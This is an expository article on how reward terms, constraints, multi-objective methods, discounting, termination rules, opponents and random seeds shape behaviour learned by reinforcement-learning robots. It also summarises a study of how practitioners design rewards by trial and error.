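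Another remedy is to replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its ideal value. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfall is 10 for each of the extreme policies and 6 for the balanced one, so the balanced policy is chosen. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark of allocation problems, found that a smoothed version performed most robustly when the front was far from convex. The ideal values are usually unknown, so the benchmark estimates them during training. The designer still has to set the weights.

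### A limit instead of a weight

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer sets a limit on some cost instead of pricing it. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a separate cost signal, such as metres in the zone or collisions. The aim is the highest expected return J_R among policies whose expected cost J_C is at most d. A common way to solve the problem uses a Lagrangian:

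L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm learns. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm improves the policy using the reward minus λ times the cost. It then measures the average cost and adjusts the multiplier, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

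Suppose the robot can take the gap or the detour, the limit is 2 m in the zone per trip, and the step size is 0.1. At λ = 0 the robot takes the gap and exceeds the limit by 2 m, so λ rises by 0.2 at each update until it reaches 0.8 and the robot switches to the detour. The detour is 2 m under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.6 and the robot returns to the gap. The two routes then alternate for as long as training continues. Averaged over training, the robot meets the limit exactly. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, the robot will either take the gap and break the limit on every trip, or take the detour on every trip. This example assumes that the robot finds the best route after every update. Real policies change more slowly and partly at random, which may make the alternation less sharp.

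If the 12 m route with 2 m in the zone is also available, it meets the limit on every trip and is shorter than the detour, so it is the best deterministic solution to the constrained problem. The algorithm still doesn't find it, because for any fixed λ the policy maximises a weighted sum. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that many methods presented as constrained optimisation or as a search over many policies fundamentally rely on linear scalarisation.

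A limit is easier for people to understand and discuss than a weight. "At most 2 m per trip" means the same thing in every building, but the weight that achieves it depends on the available routes. The limit also stays valid if the designer rescales the reward. If the reward subtracted twice as much for every metre, the switch between the routes would move from 0.75 to 1.5, and the multiplier would adjust automatically.

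The designer still has to know which limits are achievable. If no policy can finish the task within a cost limit, the multiplier keeps rising until the best policy is to stay still and incur no cost. An excessive proximity weight causes the same failure, but here the algorithm raises the weight automatically. Abdolmaleki and colleagues object that it is difficult to say in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. They describe a 2019 method by Bohez and colleagues that minimises costs while keeping the return above a minimum, which instead requires knowing the achievable return.

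The limit may not hold during training either. In the example, the robot exceeds it under the first four values of λ, which is harmless in simulation but serious on a physical robot. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* aims for an algorithm that keeps every policy it runs during learning within the limits.

Some methods compare estimated values directly with a threshold instead of using a multiplier. Ding and colleagues warn that small errors can then have large effects. In Space Traders, the policy that takes 8.5 units succeeds 85% of the time, below the 88% threshold. If the learner overestimates that rate by three percentage points, the policy appears to meet the threshold and replaces the correct one. An equally small error in a weighted sum would change the choice only between policies with nearly equal scores.

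### Training many policies and choosing later

Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) often produces a set of policies with different trade-offs, and the user picks one after seeing what each achieves. With the two routes, the user would choose between a 10 m route with 4 m in the zone and a 13 m route that avoids it. That is much easier than deciding before training how much a metre in the zone should count, as a designer using a weighted sum must do.

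Training a separate policy for every set of weights takes a lot of computation. Friedman and Fontaine instead used DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, to train one network that receives the weights as an additional input. Each time the particle moved, they stored the experience several times with different random weights and recalculated the reward for each. They could do this because they knew the reward formula. This let the network learn about many trade-offs from the same movement.

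On the particle task, the trained network used more fuel and arrived sooner as the weight on time increased. Its total cost was close to the theoretical best, but it moved differently from the best plan. For low weights on time, the best plan is to accelerate fully and then coast, while the network saved fuel by accelerating more gently. When the weight on time was zero, the best policy was to stay still, but the network kept applying a small acceleration without reaching the goal. The network also learned appropriate trade-offs in two dimensions, with four weights.

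Lu and colleagues tested their randomness bonus in harder tasks with their algorithm, CAPQL, which also takes the weights as an input. They split the usual reward into its components for each of four simulated walking and running robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid) and trained CAPQL with five seeds on each. CAPQL learned faster than three versions of earlier methods and had a higher average weighted return. Two of these versions could choose only among five values for each part of the action, a handicap in continuous control. The third used continuous actions, but its results varied far more between seeds than CAPQL's.

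Lu and colleagues also varied the size of the bonus for Hopper. Larger bonuses made training faster and more stable, but the largest, with a coefficient of 0.8, reduced the final return. They drew the weights from a cone around equal weighting, so the tests don't cover extreme preferences. The average weighted return doesn't measure how much the robot's movement changed with the weights, so a network that ignored them and always walked reasonably well might score respectably.

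The number of policies a set needs depends on how the user will choose among them. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), the deterministic policies that are optimal under some weights are enough if the user's utility is a weighted sum or if mixing policies is acceptable. A user needs the rest of the Pareto front, including policies like (4, 4), only if they have some other utility and also insist on deterministic policies. Hayes and colleagues note that the front often contains infinitely many policies. For finite tasks with known dynamics, Li and colleagues trace the whole front without trying weights, by starting from one corner of the front and examining the policies that differ from it in one state. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no finite list of such policies to examine.

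A set of policies leaves the final choice to the user, but it contains only trade-offs among the objectives that the designer included. If these were speed and collisions, the set would include a policy that keeps more clearance only by accident. Users also can't tell much about how each policy moves from its objective values, so they may need further analysis before they choose.

### Preferences that do not depend on reward scale

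The effect of each weight in a summed reward depends on the units of its term, so equal weights don't mean equal importance. Abdolmaleki and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with MO-MPO, which combines the objectives' influence on the policy instead of their rewards.

MO-MPO keeps a separate estimate Q_k of the return for each objective k. At each update it works out how the current policy π_old would change if only that objective mattered:

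q_k(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(Q_k(s, a) / η_k)

For each objective k, the algorithm adjusts the old policy to get a distribution q_k in which actions with a high return for that objective are more likely. The number η_k controls the size of this change. The algorithm sets η_k so that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between q_k and the old policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is no more than ε_k. It then fits one new policy to all the q_k together. The designer sets only the ε_k, and a larger value gives that objective more influence. If someone multiplies an objective's rewards by 20, η_k also becomes 20 times larger and the policy stays the same.

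Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared MO-MPO with a version that used a weighted sum. They trained policies for a wide range of preferences with each method. The scores below are hypervolumes, which measure the range of outcomes that at least one trained policy equals or beats, measured from a fixed poor outcome. Larger scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Weighted sum | MO-MPO |
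|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running, energy penalty | 5.0 million | 5.9 million |
| Same, penalty ten times larger | 26 million | 69 million |
| Robot hand pressing a block, impact penalty | 16.2 | 16.4 |
| Robot hand turning a dial, impact penalty | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Robot hand lifting and orienting a peg | 28,000 | 28,000 |

The advantage is large only in the second row, where the policies trained with weighted sums no longer ran well. A designer could cancel the larger penalty by dividing its weight by ten, so this result mostly shows the effect of not adjusting the weights. In the last row, the objectives don't conflict and the method makes no difference. On another task, where a humanoid copied recorded human movements, the weighted sum had the larger hypervolume, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute to policies that gave one objective far too much or too little priority.

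Some of the benefit comes from estimating the return for each objective separately rather than from the new way of stating preferences. The weighted-sum version in the table also uses separate estimates. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained the running humanoid with a single estimate for the summed reward, it achieved similar task rewards with twice the energy penalty, and the hypervolume was less than a tenth as large.

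They also trained a physical Sawyer arm to insert a peg into a hole without pressing hard. MO-MPO improved both objectives throughout training, while the two policies trained with weighted sums first concentrated on one. Each result comes from a single training run.

The scale of the rewards can carry information, and MO-MPO discards some of it by ignoring that scale. Suppose the fork between the gap and the detour is the only decision in the task. MO-MPO then takes into account that the detour is longer but not by how much, so it treats a detour of 130 m the same as one of 13 m. In a task with many decisions, the relative size of the differences between states does matter. Even then, the ε values only set how much each objective influences an update. They don't set an exchange rate between objectives, so a designer who knows that a collision is as bad as ten minutes of delay can't enter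 that fact directly.

### Tests instead of weights

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025) replaces the reward formula with tests on whole trajectories. A pass-fail test sets a requirement, such as an average speed of at least 8 m/s. An indicative test gives a number, such as the average speed, that helps the robot improve before it can pass.

The algorithm compares pairs of trajectories. If both pass every test, they tie. Otherwise the one that passes more tests wins. If they pass the same number, the algorithm goes through the tests from hardest to easiest, judged by past pass rates, and prefers the trajectory that passes the first test on which they differ. If they pass exactly the same tests, it compares the indicative results, starting with the one that has improved least. A neural network learns a return for whole trajectories from these comparisons,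 and a second network divides that return into rewards for single steps. An ordinary algorithm such as SAC then trains the policy on these rewards.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with ten seeds per task. In Walker-Run, a two-legged robot has to run fast while keeping its torso high and upright. They compared two versions of the method with SAC trained on the benchmark's own reward. The figures are averages over ten test runs of the best policy.

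| Measure | Target | SAC, benchmark reward | Tests, version 1 | Tests, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness (cosine of torso angle) | at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Torso height | at least 1.2 m | 1.12 m | 1.30 m | 1.26 m |
| Speed | at least 8 m/s | 6.80 m/s | 6.78 m/s | 6.45 m/s |

The benchmark's reward gives height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the SAC robot ran too low and more upright than necessary. The test-driven robots met both posture targets and lifted their legs higher, and in the first version they ran at about the same speed as the SAC robot. None of the policies reached the speed target. When Yu and colleagues added a test for a torso height of 1.5 m at some point in the run, the robot learned to jump as it ran, without anyone choosing a weight for jumping.

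On other tasks, the method did similarly to or better than SAC trained with the benchmark reward. With PPO in place of SAC, it did about as well on several tasks and clearly worse on others. The speed targets for two of the other robots are unclear because the list of tests and the table of results swap them.

Tests can select compromises that weights can't. If the robot must travel at most 12 m with at most 2 m in the zone, the 12 m route passes both tests and beats the other two routes, which pass one each. The learned reward can favour that route directly because it isn't restricted to a weighted sum of length and metres in the zone.

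The trade-offs return when no trajectory passes every test. Without the 12 m route, the gap and the detour each pass one test, and the robot prefers whichever route passes the test with the lower past pass rate. Its training history therefore determines its preference. Favouring trajectories that pass more tests also amounts to weighting the tests equally, so a trajectory that hits a pillar but passes the speed and smoothness tests beats one that avoids the pillar but fails those two. Yu and colleagues say that designers can change the order of priority to suit the task, which is probably advisable when one of the tests is for safety.

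The choice of thresholds also affects the learned behaviour. When Yu and colleagues tightened the uprightness requirement from 0.9 to 0.99, with a speed target of 8 m/s, the robot's speed fell by almost a quarter, from 7.34 to 5.55 m/s. A designer who picked 0.99 because it sounded strict enough would have lost that speed. A trajectory that passes every test also gains nothing from doing better, so training doesn't encourage a robot that barely meets a safety threshold to improve its margin.

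### A limit on collisions is not a limit on clearance

All of these methods depend on what the designer decides to measure. If the designer replaces a collision penalty with a limit of zero collisions, the robot needs only enough clearance to cover the errors that occur in training, as it does with a large penalty.

Hao's arm with the largest collision penalty and no proximity penalty collided in about 1% of episodes at the training radius, so it would have satisfied a limit of 2%. It still failed in most episodes with the thickest pillars. A multiplier might have led to a somewhat different policy, but a collision limit would not have favoured a wider path.

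The same gap would appear in a set of policies trained on speed and collisions, or in a test that checks only for contact. To get clearance, the designer has to measure it, for instance by limiting the distance travelled within 8 cm of an obstacle or by testing the smallest clearance in each episode. These two measures can favour different paths, because one brief pass at 1 cm barely adds to the distance travelled near obstacles but fails almost any minimum-clearance test.

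## How much of the behaviour comes from the training set-up rather than the reward?

In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated cheetah to run, using the same reward and algorithm but different random seeds. When they started three of the policies from the same position, one began with a small hop, another walked first, and the third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump. Across 18 control tasks with ten seeds each, standard algorithms earned high returns, but policies from different seeds chose very different actions.

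A reward ranks policies but doesn't strictly determine behaviour, because several policies may tie for first place and training may end with a lower-ranked one.

### Ties, local optima and unfinished training

If an obstacle stands exactly halfway between a robot and its goal, passing on the left earns the same return as passing on the right, so training on this reward cannot show which side is better. A small difference in return has a similar effect, because the randomness of training can hide it.

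A robot can also get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that any small change makes worse even though a very different policy would be better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes this in Swimmer, a simulated robot in a water-like fluid that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) reports an average of 361 on the same task, so flailing is far from the best policy. Reward terms can create such local optima. According to *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016), penalties for effort and falling make it attractive early in training to stay at the starting point or dive slowly forward.

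Or training may have stopped too soon. The random search study ran its algorithm with 100 seeds on six locomotion tasks. It succeeded about 70% of the time, except on Walker2d, where the rate was 20%. Some of the failed seeds would have reached a high return with more training, while others led to local optima. On the slower seeds, the simulated humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirling motion.

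An odd gait doesn't reveal which of these causes produced it, but the returns give some indication.

| Cause | Return compared with the best run | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | the same | the difference can remain |
| Local optimum | lower | little or none |
| Unfinished training | lower | the gap closes |

This comparison fails if every run is stuck in a local optimum, because equal returns then look like a tie. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) attributes its humanoid's odd gaits to gaps in the task specification, local optima or both. It also found large differences between seeds.

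The training method can affect which of several good policies a robot learns. Hussing and colleagues modified the bonus for random actions that SAC-type algorithms use, making it larger wherever the algorithm's two estimates of the return differed. With a suitable setting, the divergence between policies trained with different seeds fell by about two orders of magnitude without reducing the return, and all three cheetahs started with a wide jump. Policies that are more random look more alike by this measure, which may explain part of the fall, but the actions also became more similar.

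### The discount factor changes the effective weights

A collision penalty of 10 that comes 100 steps ahead counts as 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 3.66 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, but as only 0.06 when γ is 0.95. Suppose that cutting a corner earns 1 now and leads to this collision. The best policy then cuts the corner at γ = 0.95 but not at γ = 0.99, even though the weight on collisions is the same.

Changing the penalty's weight can't fully undo the change in discounting. Multiplying the weight by 62 would restore the delayed penalty at γ = 0.95, but it would also multiply the penalty for an immediate collision by 62.

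The control rate matters for the same reason. At 50 steps per second, a collision two seconds away is 100 steps away. If the designer doubles the rate and keeps γ at 0.99, the same collision is 200 steps away, and the penalty counts as 1.34 instead of 3.66.

### How episodes begin and end

Ending episodes early can teach a robot to crash, as it did with Hao's robot arm in a preliminary run. It also changes the training data. *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020) notes that when a robot falls and can't get up, the data fills with samples of it struggling on the ground. Ending the episode at the fall returns the robot to more useful states.

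The effect of termination can also depend on whether an algorithm takes random actions during training. The standard humanoid task gives a bonus of 5 per step until the robot falls, so standing still for 1,000 steps scores almost 5,000, compared with the random search study's success threshold of 6,000. The study's policies are deterministic, and they learned to stand still until the researchers removed the bonus from training. The researchers suggest that the bonus was meant for algorithms whose random actions keep the robot moving anyway.

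Random actions can make an unstable robot fall suddenly. When Henderson and colleagues trained Hopper, a one-legged robot of this kind, with DDPG, the policy learned only to survive until the time limit.

The starting positions determine which situations the robot learns to handle. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained four simulated robots with TD3, using ten seeds. Some policies always started from nearly the same pose, while others started from a wide range of joint angles. The table compares their returns when all are tested from the wide range.

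| Robot | Share of the joint range used in the test | Trained on the same range | Trained on nearly one pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 100% | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 2,002 | 2,118 |
| Hopper | 30% | 1,358 | 761 |
| Walker2D | 50% | 1,793 | 199 |

The two-legged walker trained from nearly a single starting pose scored 2,459 when tested from that pose, so the usual test would not have revealed the problem. The cheetah did well either way. Reda and colleagues think this is because it is stable on the ground and quickly reaches similar states from many starting poses. Training from a wider range of poses usually slowed learning and reduced the final return.

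Varying the robot or its surroundings can also change the gait. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes simulated cheetahs whose gait changed as their training environments became more varied. Some could recover after falling on their faces. These descriptions come from videos of one training run per setting, so they are only suggestive.

### What the agent can observe

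A robot can't learn to respond to something it can't detect, whatever the reward, but extra observations don't always help. When Reda and colleagues removed the signals indicating which parts of a robot touch the ground, the return fell for the four-legged Ant but not for the other three robots. Adding a signal for the phase of the stride made Hopper learn faster but didn't improve its final return.

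How a network processes observations can also affect behaviour. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones that observe their opponents' positions and velocities. One version put these numbers in a fixed-length list, with zeros for missing opponents. It crashed into gates more often than into opponents. The full version used an attention encoder, a network component that accepts any number of opponents in any order, and did not have this problem.

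### Racing drones trained with different opponents

Geles and colleagues trained all their drones with PPO but varied which other drones, if any, each one trained with. In single-agent training, a drone flew alone. In independent training, four drones with separate networks learned together. In fictitious self-play, one drone learned against saved earlier versions of itself. In league play, a drone faced earlier versions of itself 75% of the time and otherwise faced opponents from a fixed pool of 20 single-agent and independently trained policies.

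The main test was 64,000 simulated four-drone races with mixed opponents. In a separate test, copies of one policy raced each other. Race completion is the share of the three-lap course that a drone flies before a crash ends its race.

| Training | Average lap, mixed races | Result in mixed races | Result with four copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | 4.93 s | highest crash rate; most races unfinished | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
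| Independent | 5.02 s | fewer crashes than single-agent | about 60% completion |
| Fictitious self-play | 5.06 s | about 80% completion | about 90% completion |
| League play | 4.96 s | highest completion | about 90% completion |

Most crashes involved another drone rather than a gate or wall. Averaged over races with one to eight copies of the same policy, the crash rate was 23% for league play and 78% for single-agent training. Single-agent policies still won the largest share of the mixed races, because they were fast when they did not crash.

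Attributing these differences to the opponents first requires checking which reward terms could apply. Geles and colleagues give one formula for all the drones, but a drone flying alone can't trigger every term in it.

| Reward term | Drone training alone | Drone training with others |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, 1 per metre towards the next gate | active | active |
| Penalty for fast rotation | active | active |
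| Penalty within 20 cm of an opponent | never applies | active |
| Bonus for race position, up to 0.01 per step | constant at most | active |
| Penalty for hitting a gate or wall | active | active |
| Penalty for hitting another drone | never applies | active |

Several differences between single-agent and multi-agent training could explain the lone drone's crashes. It had no opponents to learn from, didn't observe any and received no penalty for approaching them. The experiment can't show how much each difference contributed.

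The gap between 60% and 90% is more informative, because the same reward terms seem to have been active for both methods. The independently trained drones learned to avoid their own training partners almost perfectly by taking complementary racing lines. Four copies of one such policy all try to fly the same line, so they collide. Fictitious self-play also reached about 90%, so the league's varied opponents can't explain the gap. Training against earlier versions of itself prepares a drone well for racing its own copies.

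The league opponents probably helped in the mixed races and in races with more than four copies. League play did better than fictitious self-play in both, though its completion rate fell to 56% with eight copies. But the mixed races also favoured league play, because its training had included single-agent and independent policies, two of the five kinds in the test.

The choice of opponents can also change how much a drone learns from the proximity penalty, even when the penalty's weight is fixed. Drones on complementary lines presumably come within 20 cm of each other less often, so they receive the penalty less often.

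### The collision penalty hidden in the termination rule

The stated penalty for hitting another drone is 1 plus 0.01 times the speed in m/s, or 1.15 at 15 m/s. But nine out of ten such collisions also end the episode in training. At 15 m/s and 50 steps per second, a drone earns about 0.3 per step for progress. With Geles and colleagues' discount factor of 0.985, the future progress is worth about

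0.3 / (1 − 0.985) = 20

When a crash ends the episode, the agent therefore loses about 17 times as much reward from lost progress as from the stated penalty. At γ = 0.95, the lost progress would be worth only 6. In this task, the termination rule and the discount factor deter collisions much more than the penalty does.

The proximity penalty is also small over most of its range. At 15 m/s, it is 0.001 per step at 20 cm from the opponent, 0.035 at 15 cm and 1.15 at the collision distance of 10 cm.

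Geles and colleagues varied the coefficient that multiplies speed in this penalty, normally 0.01, and tested four league-play policies for each value. Raising the coefficient made flight slower and safer. At 0.01, the drones completed over 89% of the course. The reward still affected behaviour when the training method stayed the same.

This sweep doesn't isolate the proximity penalty, because the same coefficient also multiplies speed in the penalty for hitting another drone. The sweep also leaves the fixed part of both penalties unchanged, so reducing the coefficient from 0.01 to zero would lower the penalties at 15 m/s by only 13%. Raising it to 0.1 would more than double them. Geles and colleagues don't say whether the four policies for each value come from separate training runs.

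The simulator also affected the learned behaviour. In one test, two drones flew in circles, with one drone half a metre above the other. The reward was for holding a constant speed and had no term for avoiding the downward airflow from the upper drone's propellers. When training included this airflow, the lower drone learned to speed up and get ahead. Without the simulated airflow, it stayed near or behind the upper drone.

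### When the opponent changes the incentive

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) varied both the reward and the number of drones. One reward function rewarded progress towards the next gate at every step. The other mainly rewarded passing gates and finishing a lap first. With this sparser reward, training against an opponent worked best, and the resulting policy won an average of 91% of its simulated races against the other kinds of policy. With the progress reward, adding an opponent and a reward for overtaking brought no improvement.

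Pasumarti and colleagues say that the two versions with the sparse reward differ only in the number of agents, but adding an opponent changes the drone's incentive to hurry as well as its experience. The reward is 10 for passing a gate in the lead and 5 otherwise, plus 50 for completing a lap in the lead. A drone flying alone is always in the lead, so it can collect the full amounts at any speed. A drone with an opponent loses half the gate reward and the whole lap bonus if it falls behind.

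The progress reward produced no successful runs out of 50 on either track with obstacles. Drones trained alone with the sparse reward succeeded in 98% of runs on one track and none on the other. Pasumarti and colleagues say the progress reward failed because it discourages the drone from moving away from the gate. However, the progress reward is a change in potential, so apart from discounting, it adds up to the same total on every route to the gate, and the best policy should still go around the obstacle. Training seems more likely to have got stuck in a local optimum, which starting some episodes on the far side of the obstacle might prevent.

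### Seeds and implementations

Henderson and colleagues trained the simulated HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were far enough apart to look like the results of different algorithms (p = 0.0016). The p-value probably overstates the significance of the difference, because it was calculated from points along whole learning curves, which aren't independent. Even so, five runs were clearly too few to give a reliable average.

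Returns also differed widely between implementations of the same algorithm. With the same network size and settings, three published versions of TRPO averaged returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. In one version of PPO, replacing a small policy network with a larger one lowered the return from 2,201 to −1,180.

Multiplying the whole reward by a constant leaves the best policies unchanged, but it affected learning. When Henderson and colleagues multiplied the reward on HalfCheetah by less than 0.01, DDPG failed to learn.

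Some of this variation is avoidable. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that minor fixes to the implementation greatly reduced differences between seeds in continuous control. Selective reporting can also hide variation. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tried to reproduce early results for SAC and came closer when it kept only the best 5 of 30 seeds, a method it calls bad practice. This doesn't prove that the original researchers selected their seeds.

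Choosing among training seeds can be sensible when the aim is to deploy one robot, but the selection test then shapes the robot's behaviour alongside the reward. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained from some seeds learned to turn a peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and often failed on a physical robot. The researchers therefore trained policies from several seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions.

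Starting conditions can cause more variation than seeds. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) trained a policy to bow a simulated string, using five seeds and ten starting conditions, and measured the share of time the string vibrated in the regular pattern of a normal bowed note. Averages differed by 1.3 percentage points between seeds and by 19.4 points between starting conditions. Results for individual conditions varied more between seeds. With 20 seeds, the typical standard deviation was 10.3 points for an average of three starts.

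### What a reward ablation needs

A reward ablation retrains the robot with one term removed or altered. Showing that the term caused a change in behaviour requires several seeds for each reward. If success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 17 seeds per reward give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With five seeds per reward, the true difference has to be about 20 points for the same chance of detection.

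*Why2Speak* (2026), a study outside continuous control, trained policies on two reward objectives with three seeds each. Across seeds, its behavioural measure ranged from −0.070 to 0.110 for one objective and from 0.063 to 0.110 for the other. A comparison based on a single run of each could therefore have favoured either objective, depending on the seeds.

The comparison should also score both groups of policies on the same task metric, such as collisions or clearance. The tests should use the same starting states and the same amount of randomness in the actions.

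A comparison of rewards should keep the other settings fixed, including the discount factor, the termination rule, the observations, the opponents, the code and the amount of training. Hao largely did this when he removed the proximity penalty, so his result supports a causal claim about his task and settings. Fixed settings can still favour one reward if the designer tuned them for it, so repeating the comparison with another algorithm, as Hao did, strengthens the claim.

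An ablation that removes a penalty from the reward measures how the penalty affects the policy the robot learns, which may differ from how it affects the optimal policy. Scoring every policy under both rewards, with and without the penalty, can reveal such a difference. If a policy trained without the penalty earns a higher return under the full reward than the policies trained with it, the policies trained with it are not optimal for their own reward. At least part of the difference in behaviour then comes from training that got stuck or stopped too soon.

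## How do designers choose reward terms, and what goes wrong?

Most designers choose reward terms by trial and error. They write a reward function, train a policy with it, then revise the reward based on the result and train again. Booth, Knox and colleagues found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) that 22 of 24 practitioners had refined their most recent reward this way. Half of the 24 had written it for a robotics task. To judge a new version, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted some measure of performance, but only two scored example trajectories. Knox and colleagues also asked researchers who had published reward functions for driving how they had chosen them. All eight who described their process had adjusted terms or weights until the car drove satisfactorily.

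Designers test different versions of a reward because it's hard to predict behaviour from a formula. But they usually test every version with the same algorithm and similar settings, so the one they choose may work well only with those. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data but fails on new data.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

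Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes hungry again after any step without eating. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

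A reward function here is four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric, in that order, is (0, 0, 1, 1). Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, which keeps its estimates of return in a table. They ranked the rewards by total steps without hunger over 2,000 training episodes, averaged over ten runs. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

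They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people wrote by hand. The algorithms were PPO, Q-learning, A2C (an older relative of PPO) and DDQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network). The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column converts this correlation into the share of reward pairs that both rankings order the same way, ignoring ties.

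| Comparison | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| The other three pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 | 46% to 50% |

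The ranking of two rewards in one setting therefore predicted their ranking in another little better than chance. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), the agent averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 6 at 0.99. This difference persisted in 1,000 further runs.

The correlations probably overstate the problem. Averages of ten runs are noisy, and noise alone lowers a rank correlation. For example, one handwritten reward averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 runs, the averages were about 28 and 3. Many of the 5,196 rewards also don't describe the task properly, and changing the discount factor can change the best policy under such a reward. The totals cover all of training, so a reward that leads to a good policy slowly gets a low score.

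In the retests, a reward equivalent to the task metric worked well across several settings, though not all. The best reward at a discount factor of 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5), which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. All episodes have the same length, so the constant doesn't change the best policy. In 1,000 new runs at a discount factor of 0.8, this reward averaged 54 steps without hunger per episode, compared with 44 for the reward that originally ranked first at that discount factor. At 0.5, it was about level with the original winner. The plain task metric was the best of the 107 handwritten rewards for both PPO and A2C. At the higher learning rate, however, such a reward averaged 27 steps, compared with 38 for the best reward.

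### What experts did in an hour

Booth and colleagues then observed 30 people designing a reward for the same task. All had research experience with reinforcement learning or had passed a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, an algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6-by-6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4-by-4 grid.

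Every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone, but 29 of the 30 participants also rewarded or penalised something else. Participants tried about four rewards each. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted an invalid reward, meaning that in at least one layout its best policy did worse on the task metric than the best possible policy. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, but only 14 were valid with food and water as far apart as possible. The food and water locations changed at random with each new agent, so a participant could easily miss the hard layouts.

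The main cause was that participants judged each state on its own. Of the 30, 25 reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being only hungry is acceptable and being both is worst, and then gave each state a number to match. One of them submitted (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). The order looks sensible, but a learning agent maximises the sum over the whole episode. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. A successful trip to the food earns roughly:

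- 9 steps there, only hungry: 9 × 0.3 = 2.7
- about 10 steps of eating: 10 × 1 = 10
- 9 steps back, hungry and thirsty: 9 × (−1) = −9

The trip to the food earns a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 per step, so it does better by never eating. This estimate overestimates the trip's reward, because it leaves out the times when the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. Under the task metric, waiting at the water earns nothing.

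Only about 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues studied the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. They trained new agents with every reward these participants had tried, using PPO, A2C and DDQN with standard settings. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had tried but not submitted a reward that beat their final choice with at least one of the algorithms. In the most striking case they describe, DDQN agents averaged 28 steps without hunger per episode when trained with the rejected reward, and 0.2 with the submitted one.

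The 68% is weaker evidence than it looks. To count, a rejected reward had to beat the submitted one by only four steps per 200-step episode, with any one of three algorithms. True overfitting would also require the submitted reward to do better in the participant's own settings, which Booth and colleagues did not use for this test. The 53% is stronger evidence because it comes from calculating the best policy for each reward and doesn't depend on training.

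### Does this apply to robots?

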